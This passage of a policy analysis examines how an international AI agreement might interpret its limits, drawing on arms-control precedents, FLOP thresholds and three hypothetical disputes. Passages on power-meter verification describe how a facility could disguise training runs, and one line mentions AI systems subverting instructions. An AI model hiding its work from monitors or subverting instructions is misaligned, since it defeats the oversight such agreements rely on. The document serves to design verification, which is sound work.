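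The excluded countries matter to whether the agreement lasts. Scher and colleagues think an American pause would last only about six months before China caught up, and that a US-China agreement without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years as other countries caught up. The agreement also depends on monitoring chip production, much of which takes place outside the US and China. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of those chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could demand a say in return for their cooperation. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may admit countries with this kind of leverage, but each new member would bring another veto and slow decisions.

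The draft's commentary compares the council to the "Board of Governors" of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, presumably meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency's board. That board has 35 members, so the comparison fits the website's 15-member council better than a council of two.

### Other ways to share power

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a group of allies build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), together instead of banning it. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The model is Intelsat, the international satellite organization founded in 1964, which weighted its members' votes by how much they had invested. If the project copied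 this rule, the United States would probably have the most votes and the smaller founders would have some influence.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* compares this plan with a project led by the UN. The smaller group would be more feasible and less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council, but it would also be less legitimate and less likely to include China, and leaving China out could lead to a race or a conflict. It would also do less to settle what a red line means, because China would not have to accept a definition of unauthorized self-improvement that the founders agreed on for their own project.

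Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can adopt an authoritative interpretation of its trade agreements by a three-fourths majority, but may not use this power to get around the amendment rules, according to South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026). With 166 members, that majority is 125 votes. A similar rule in an AI agreement would prevent one government from blocking a definition, but it could also bind the United States and China to a reading that both had rejected.

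No decision rule avoids this trade-off completely. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* quotes the point that a higher required majority makes decisions harder to reach but leaves fewer states outvoted. The overview also lists concurrent majorities, which require a majority in each of several blocs. MIRI's 15-member council could use a simple form of this by requiring eight votes, including those of the United States and China, to change a threshold. The other 13 members would have some influence over the definitions, but none of them could block a change alone. The council would act more slowly than a two-member one, because the United States and China would have to agree and then persuade six more governments.

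## The speed of definitional change compared with the speed of AI progress

Whoever interprets an AI agreement will need time to settle a definition, and developers will keep changing their systems in the meantime. The arms control cases give some idea of how long this might take. For each case, the table measures the time from the event that first prompted governments to take a position on the unclear term.

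| Dispute | Clock starts | Text agreed | Text in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval units' tanks (CFE) | November 1990: the Soviet Union leaves them out of its figures | June 1991, just under 7 months | November 1992, 2 years |
| Novichok agents (OPCW) | October 2018: first proposal to list them | November 2019, 13 months | June 2020, 20 months |
| "Tested in an ABM mode" (SCC) | Early 1975: US complaint about the SA-5 radar | November 1978, nearly 4 years | Same day |
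| "Strategic" ballistic missile (SCC) | Late 1993: talks begin | September 1997, nearly 4 years | Never |
| "Low concentration" of PFIB (OPCW) | April 1997: the convention enters into force without a figure | December 2009, 12 years 7 months | Left to each government; the US limit is still looser |
| Aerosolized drugs for law enforcement (OPCW) | October 2002: Moscow theater siege | December 2021, 19 years | Same day, but Russia and others reject it |
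| Krasnoyarsk radar (SCC) | July 1983: a US satellite detects it | None; the Soviet Union conceded after 6 years | |
| "Other physical principles" (SCC) | October 1985: the US broad interpretation | None before the treaty ended in 2002 | |
| Terms of Article I (BWC) | 1994: negotiators receive a mandate to define them | None after 32 years | |
| Converted tubes and bombers (BCC) | 2015: Russia cannot confirm the tube conversions | None before the treaty expired in 2026 | |
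| New "kinds" of arms (BCC) | 2019: experts discuss Russia's new weapons | None before the treaty expired in 2026 | |

Some of these starting dates are debatable. Counting from the Salisbury poisoning instead of the first proposal would add seven months to the Novichok case. The 19 years for aerosolized drugs start with the siege, when Russia's health minister said the convention did not ban the chemical. Counting from Switzerland's 2008 paper gives 13 years, and counting from the sponsors' 2019 draft gives just over two. The longest figure seems the right comparison for AI, because police could have used such drugs at any time before the question was settled.

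The table leaves out the Biological Weapons Convention's additional understandings because no government openly disputed them. Even so, the 1996 understanding on the use of biological weapons came 24 years after governments signed the convention.

Six of the eleven disputes ended in an agreed text, and the median time to reach one was nearly four years.

### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests an AI system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 3 the model had scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This increase took less time than the CFE dispute, the fastest in the table. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra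 became the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), but only with a specially adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

AI improved similarly fast in mathematics. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Fourteen months later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

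Test scores stop at 100 percent, so they are a poor measure of growth over several years. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the model would have a 50 percent chance of completing. In March 2025, this horizon was about 50 minutes for the leading models, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

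The latest models have become too capable for METR to measure reliably. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If that model was near 16 hours, the horizon had grown about 19-fold in 14 months, doubling about every 3.3 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

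METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April.

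### What a delay costs

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a delay of T months. The next table shows this growth factor for the time horizon, using the long-run doubling time of seven months and a doubling time of 3.5 months.

| Delay | Growth if d = 7 months | Growth if d = 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (CFE, to agreement) | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20 months (Novichok agents, to entry into force) | 7 times | 53 times |
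| 45 months (the 1978 ABM statement) | 86 times | about 7,400 times |

Over the 19 years that the aerosol question took, even the slower rate would multiply task length by seven billion. A 50-minute task would become one of about 670,000 years, so the formula is useless over such a period. It is more believable for delays of a year or two, though several uncertainties remain.

Errors in the doubling time compound, but the uncertainty about acceleration matters far more. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in several ways in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent each time. A 10 percent error in a seven-month doubling time would put growth in the time horizon over 20 months anywhere between 6-fold and 9-fold. If Anthropic's speed-up carried over to the time horizon, growth over the same period would be 9-fold at the bottom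 of Lorica's range and more than 300-fold at the top.

Equal multiples of a time horizon are also not equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A government should therefore not take "seven times" to mean seven times more dangerous, or even seven times more capable.

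A more basic objection is that the tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside two companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI's models managed in practice and 41 times what Google's did. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if real work followed the same trend, it would lag the extrapolations by roughly three years at the slower rate or 18 months at the faster one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the delay from a slow commission would matter less than the table suggests, but a four-year wait for a definition would still seem long compared with any of these estimates.

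### How a FLOP threshold ages

Unlike a limit on tanks, a limit on training computation weakens over time because developers keep getting more capability from the same number of operations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

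The current rate may be much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of algorithmic efficiency and training computation. Only efficiency has sped up, so its pace must have more than doubled for capability to advance twice as fast. Efficiency would have to improve three times as fast as before if the two had contributed equally to earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if efficiency had contributed two-thirds. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, estimates that efficiency is improving two to three times as fast. Applying that range to the eight-month estimate gives a halving time of roughly 2.7 to 4 months, at least inside Anthropic.

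If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, a limit of C operations will after T months allow what C × 2^(T/h) operations would have allowed at the start. MIRI's draft agreement sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five times the limit. A developer could match such a model within the limit after 19 months if the halving time is eight months, and after nine months if it is four. Both periods are shorter than the 20 months the OPCW needed to list the Novichok agents.

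The lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP also becomes outdated. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, then after about four and a half years a training run below this threshold, which needs no approval, could produce what the parties originally prohibited. If it halves every four months, this would take a little over two years.

These figures overstate the problem once an agreement is in effect, because the draft also restricts research on algorithms, which should lengthen the halving time. They apply more fully to the years before then. Scher and colleagues published their thresholds in November 2025 and expected models trained at the upper limit to be more capable by the time any agreement began. Thirteen months later, the limit already allows about three times as much effective compute if the slower estimate of the halving time is right, and more than nine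 times as much if the four-month estimate is right.

Better software around a model can also raise its performance without using any training computation, so a FLOP threshold would not reflect the improvement. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7 percent with the standard one.

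### Whether the law has to keep pace

A treaty does not become unclear each time a model passes a test, because benchmark scores are not legal categories. The arms control record supports this fairly well. Tanks improved throughout the life of the CFE Treaty, but the dispute over them arose because the Soviet Union moved them to the navy. Of the eleven disputes in the first table, only three came mainly from new technology: those over theater missile defenses, SDI and Russia's new weapons. Governments caused most of the others by building, moving or using existing technology. A sevenfold increase in task length therefore does not imply seven times as many disputes.

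The reply fails if the definition itself refers to a test. If a red line had banned models that score above 90 percent on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been legal with one harness and illegal with the other, and the parties would have needed a ruling on which harness to use. They would also have needed a new test within months. METR takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model on tasks it already has, and writing harder tasks takes longer.

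Definitions based on purpose do not name a technology, so they can cover new ones without being amended. The general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention covered Novichok agents decades before the OPCW listed them, and the 1986 reading of the Biological Weapons Convention covers viruses that AI systems design today. But parties can be slow to settle what a purpose allows. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took 19 years to vote on what "law enforcement" allowed.

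Anthropic's safety policy also defines an AI threshold without reference to model size. According to Cotra, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation plausibly explains the increase. This wording will not go out of date soon, but METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values above and below two. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. On November 10, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models.

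That took only days, because a company can interpret its own policy without anyone's consent. Governments would have had more trouble, since Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that experts with access can still disagree. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

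### Faster procedures

Annexes change faster than treaties. The Novichok entries took effect 20 months after the first proposal, without ratification, and the BCC's changes to the New START Protocol applied on signature. But the OPCW's procedure would have taken about a year even if no party had objected. At the eight-month halving time, a FLOP threshold would lose almost two-thirds of its force in that year. An AI agreement could drop the final 180-day wait before a change takes effect, since developers can change a planned training run faster than governments can prepare laboratories for inspection.

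The case for emergency sessions is much weaker, because a lack of meetings seldom delayed the parties. In 1974 the SCC finished its dismantling procedures in under five hours once Moscow had sent instructions. The CFE's extraordinary conference made the settlement binding in a day, after governments had bargained for nearly seven months. When the United States asked for an emergency session of the BCC in 2023, Russia refused. An emergency session helps when governments already agree or when new facts need a quick explanation, but it can do little if one government prefers to wait.

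MIRI's draft would avoid the wait by letting the director-general make 30-day emergency changes. In 30 days, an unchanged limit would loosen by 9 percent at a halving time of eight months and by 19 percent at four months, so the director-general could easily keep up if the council approved each change. None of the five arms control bodies gave one official this power, so their record does not show whether governments would accept it.

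Default rules look more promising, although most of the evidence for them comes from disputes with bad defaults. New START's defaults rewarded delay, and neither of its main disputes ended. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for amending its annexes favors change, and Russia's objection in 2019 delayed the first Novichok proposal by only about eight months.

An AI agreement could apply the same idea by lowering its thresholds automatically unless the parties decided otherwise. To offset an eight-month halving time, the limit would have to fall by about 8 percent a month, or 65 percent a year. A four-month halving time would require cuts of 16 percent a month. The cuts would continue until the parties agreed to stop them, so a government that blocked decisions would end up with a stricter limit. None of the seven cases tested such a schedule. It would also need a good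 estimate of efficiency, because cutting too fast would soon outlaw harmless models, and cutting too slowly would leave the parties arguing over the threshold again.

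## Three AI disputes put before a commission

In the three hypothetical disputes below, the United States, China and most other countries have joined an agreement with the limits in MIRI's draft, and a commission of all the parties interprets it by consensus. The agreement also has two provisions that the draft lacks: an exemption for military and scientific facilities, and a ban on AI systems that improve themselves without human direction.

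### A training run in four parts

An American company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, under the limit of 10^24. It then trains the model further in two runs of 0.09 × 10^24 each, just under the separate limit of 10^23 for further training. American and Chinese inspectors approve all three runs. When the company applies for a fourth, also of 0.09 × 10^24, the Chinese inspectors add up the runs and refuse. They have also noticed that an older, larger model generated much of the training data. The United States complains to the commission that the limits apply to each run separately.

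The answer depends on what counts:

| What counts | Total (10^24 FLOP) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 0.8 at most | Yes |
| All four runs | 1.07 | No |
| All four runs, plus 0.15 for generating the training data | 1.22 | No |
| All of that, plus 5 for training the older model | 6.22 | No |

The European Commission (2025) has already chosen between similar readings for the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the largest models. Its guidelines count the computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any used to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. But if the new model learns from a larger model's outputs, the guidelines don't count the computation used to train the larger model. The third row of the table follows these rules.

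Excluding the larger model makes sense for a ban, because counting it would outlaw almost any model that learned from a big predecessor, but it leaves a large gap. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, advise regulators to consider that reusing an existing model can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. The company's first run might then match an ordinary run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines also exempt generated data that is publicly accessible, so a developer could apparently avoid the count by publishing the text before training on it.

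To settle the complaint, the commission would need to know which weights each run started from, how much computation it used, and where the data came from. The draft already requires developers to submit their code, data and a FLOP estimate before any run this large.

Inspectors could check the estimate with a power meter. During training, chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter outside the operator's control. The simulated meter detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator was not hiding them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

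The length of a run and the number of chips give only a rough figure for total computation, because the total also depends on how close to full speed the chips ran. At half speed, 1,000 H100s would need about nine days for the first run. The European Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so a reported 1.07 × 10^24 could be from 0.75 × 10^24 to 1.39 × 10^24. That margin is tolerable for a reporting duty but would make a ban harder to apply.

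The origin of the data would be harder to prove, because the company could have generated it on other chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) works toward proving that no undeclared work ran on a declared cluster, but it does not cover undeclared clusters. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that methods for confirming which data trained a model still need research.

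The commission could adopt an agreed statement with three rules. Runs would count together if one starts from weights another produced. Generating private training data would also count. Developers would have to keep their estimates at or below 0.77 × 10^24, so that a 30 percent error could not take them over the limit.

The United States would block this statement if it made the existing model illegal, since the first three runs and the generated data already add up to 1.13 × 10^24. China might object to counting generated data, because developers that are behind have the most to gain from a leader's outputs. Both could probably accept the rules if they applied only to new runs. The United States has a reason to settle because the fourth run cannot start without Chinese approval.

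The closest precedent is the dispute over diluted PFIB. Here too the parties can measure the quantity but disagree about whose industry should bear the burden.

### Chips moved to a military institute

China moves 2,000 H100-equivalent chips from a commercial data center to an army research institute. The institute is exempt from monitoring, and China says it will use the chips to simulate weather and weapons. The chips could complete a prohibited run of 10^24 FLOP in under six days at half speed. The United States complains that China moved them to escape the limits.

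MIRI's draft would make this harder, because parties must get approval before transferring chips and may not reassign them "to evade" the duty to declare them. It allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites but no full exemption. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers, so governments might demand an exemption before joining. The draft's rule on evasion also depends on purpose, so China could reply that the army simply needed a faster computer.

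The commission would need to know where the chips are and what they are doing. The draft's registers record serial numbers where available, so a missing batch should be noticeable. Without them, the search becomes much harder. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data center with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure about one with 1,000. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests combining satellite images, including infrared, with records from companies that supply data center equipment.

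Finding out what the chips are doing would normally require an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another party's territory, but Scher notes that no government has ever used this right. China would be unlikely to let its army be the first to be inspected under a new agreement.

A power meter on the institute's supply cable would reveal much less than a visit. The institute could try to disguise training by varying the amount of work in each step. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of metering still detected at least 87 percent of disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result. A six-day run would then take roughly 11 to 21 days, leaving more time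 for detection.

This evidence is promising, but it comes from a model of a data center. The meter also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle, possibly a weather simulation, can set it off. In the day-long test, the false-alarm rate was 0.1 percent, so 100 exempt facilities checked daily would produce about one false alarm every ten days. The commission would need a procedure for resolving false alarms, or each one could become a new dispute.

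The CFE dispute over tanks assigned to the navy is the obvious precedent, since the Soviet Union also kept its equipment but reassigned it. The commission could borrow the wording of that settlement and count every large chip cluster "irrespective of assignment". China would probably block any text that implied a violation. The US military might also resist, because the rule would apply to its own data centers.

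A deal like the one in 1991 seems more realistic. China could pledge in a separate binding statement to cap the institute at 2,000 chips, take the same number out of use elsewhere and permit a meter, without admitting that the agreement required any of this. The United States could no longer delay ratification, as it did in 1991, but it could refuse to approve sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which need every council member's consent under the draft.

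Numerical compensation would work less well for chips than it did for tanks. An extra 933 tanks would not have changed the military balance in Europe much, whereas one undetected training run could produce a prohibited model. The meter would therefore matter more than the cap. If the two governments could not agree on a meter, the United States would have a strong incentive to move some of its own chips to military laboratories.

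### An AI that designs its successor

In one month, an AI system at an American company proposes 1,200 changes to the design of the company's next model, writes the code and runs the experiments. Three employees approve every change, spending an average of 90 seconds on each, or 30 hours in total. Britain complains that the AI is improving itself without human direction. The United States replies that people approved every step.

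The company might first argue that the successor is a separate model, so no AI has improved itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses a broader definition that includes an AI building an entirely new system. The broader definition seems better for a ban, since developers could otherwise avoid the ban by training each new model from scratch.

"Human direction" is harder to interpret. It could mean that people choose the goal, that they understand each change, or only that they can stop the process. The company would have a stronger case under the wording in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which refers to "explicit human authorization", because approving a change is a way of authorizing it.

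The commission could learn much from the company's records, such as how long employees spent on each proposed change and how many they rejected. Auditors could also insert a few deliberately flawed ones to see whether employees caught them. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, including permanent auditors inside companies and automated reviews of their code. Some would be easy to introduce, but automated reviews would require outsiders to confirm that each review took place and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

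A commission would find it harder to establish how much of the research the AI was doing. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. They recommend that companies and outside organizations start collecting these figures. A commission would need several years of them to make useful comparisons.

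METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what an outside investigation can achieve now. Lorica reports that the assessment took 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in another Anthropic report gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

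People can disagree even about a number. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

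Even a more precise figure would not settle the British complaint, because the speed of the work does not show who directs it. A company could double its pace while its employees made all the important decisions, or let an AI work alone and gain very little speed.

The commission would therefore have to decide what "direction" requires. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible restrictions on self-improvement, including meaningful human control, monthly limits on capability gains and enforced pauses. Adopting "meaningful human control" would only replace one unclear phrase with another. The commission might do better to define direction by events that outsiders can check, as the 1978 ABM statement did. It could require named employees to set the goals in writing, forbid them to delegate approval to an AI, and bar the company from training the new model until inspectors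 have seen the test results. Tired employees could still approve everything without understanding it, but the worst cases would be easier to identify.

The United States would probably block this reading to protect its company's lead, and other governments with AI developers might join it. Expert opinion would put little pressure on them. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that many decision makers already treat self-improvement as a red line, while researchers still disagree about its risks and timing.

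The dispute most resembles the one over drugs for law enforcement. Experts could describe the company's approval process but, like the scientists in that case, could not say whether it met the legal standard. If the commission could vote, a majority might adopt the British reading and the United States might reject it, as Russia rejected the majority's decision on the drugs in 2021. If the commission needed consensus, it would probably issue a guideline on keeping records, and the company would finish its model in the meantime.

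A pause during the dispute would change the incentives. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) recommends that policymakers consider options for pausing specific AI research workloads. MIRI's draft lets its technical body pause training runs that show worrying capabilities, but much of the design work may happen before any run large enough to need approval. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

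### How AI differs from weapons

The Soviet government owned the SA-5 radar and could turn it off. With AI, a government would often have to get the evidence from a private company that knows more about the technology than government officials do. Arms control has faced this difficulty before, and private factories already file declarations and admit inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

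Trade secrets are a bigger problem in AI than in most arms control. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If a government gave a commission full evidence of how AI speeds up research, rival governments could use that evidence to speed up their own research.

The cover on Trident missiles let Russian inspectors count warheads without seeing their design, and some proposals for AI inspections would similarly limit what inspectors see. Scher suggests that an AI could review a company's code and report only possible violations, so inspectors would not see the rest of the code. Both sides would have to trust the reviewing AI, which is much harder to check than a metal cover.

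Software is also easy to copy, which limits the remedies. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a tank and know it is gone, but a company that deletes a prohibited model may have kept a copy. In the first dispute, the commission could stop further training but could never be sure that the finished model no longer existed. Bacteria pose much the same problem, since a laboratory can regrow a destroyed stock from one hidden vial. The Biological Weapons Convention isn't an encouraging precedent, because it has never had inspectors.

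A simple ban on AI chips is impractical because the chips are useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that shutting down all AI chips could be very harmful, because they may be supporting critical services. It also suggests excluding small clusters and types of chips that are unsuitable for large training runs. But better methods for training across many sites could make small clusters dangerous, so the commission would have to keep revising the exclusions.

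Negotiators also have few agreed ways to measure what matters most, an AI system's capability. The ABM Treaty had a formula for a radar's potential, but FLOP are only a proxy for capability. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper bound on what a model can do. A test can therefore show that a model has crossed a red line but cannot prove that it hasn't.

### Reasons for more optimism

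The strongest counterargument is that AI chips come from very few suppliers. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and two or three companies dominate production of the special memory they need. Most AI chips also depend on a manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants support. Anthrax has no comparable bottleneck, because anyone with a sample and suitable equipment can grow it. Monitoring these suppliers could make new AI chips easier to track than many of the weapons in the seven cases.

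This would help most with the second dispute and partly with the first. It would help less with chips already sold, and China is developing its own supply chain. It would do very little for the third dispute, because everyone knows where those chips are and the argument is about how people supervised their use. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem for verification, and expects it to get worse as AI systems take over research. Until then, a covert project needs scarce human experts as well as chips, which gives intelligence agencies and whistleblowers more chances to expose it.

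A commission could also build on evaluations that companies and governments already run. METR accepted Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, but kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on what was removed. If a commission copied this arrangement, the other governments would at least know how far to trust a finding whose evidence they cannot see.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must also protect trade secrets. Its guidelines on how to count computation show that an official body can write detailed AI definitions, and the Commission can revise those guidelines without a new law.

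But the European Commission is a regulator with authority over companies, whereas an international commission would depend on the consent of the governments whose companies it was judging. European officials can fine a developer that withholds its training records. If the United States or China withheld such records, the international commission could only report that they were missing, and if it made decisions by consensus, it might need that government's agreement even to do that.
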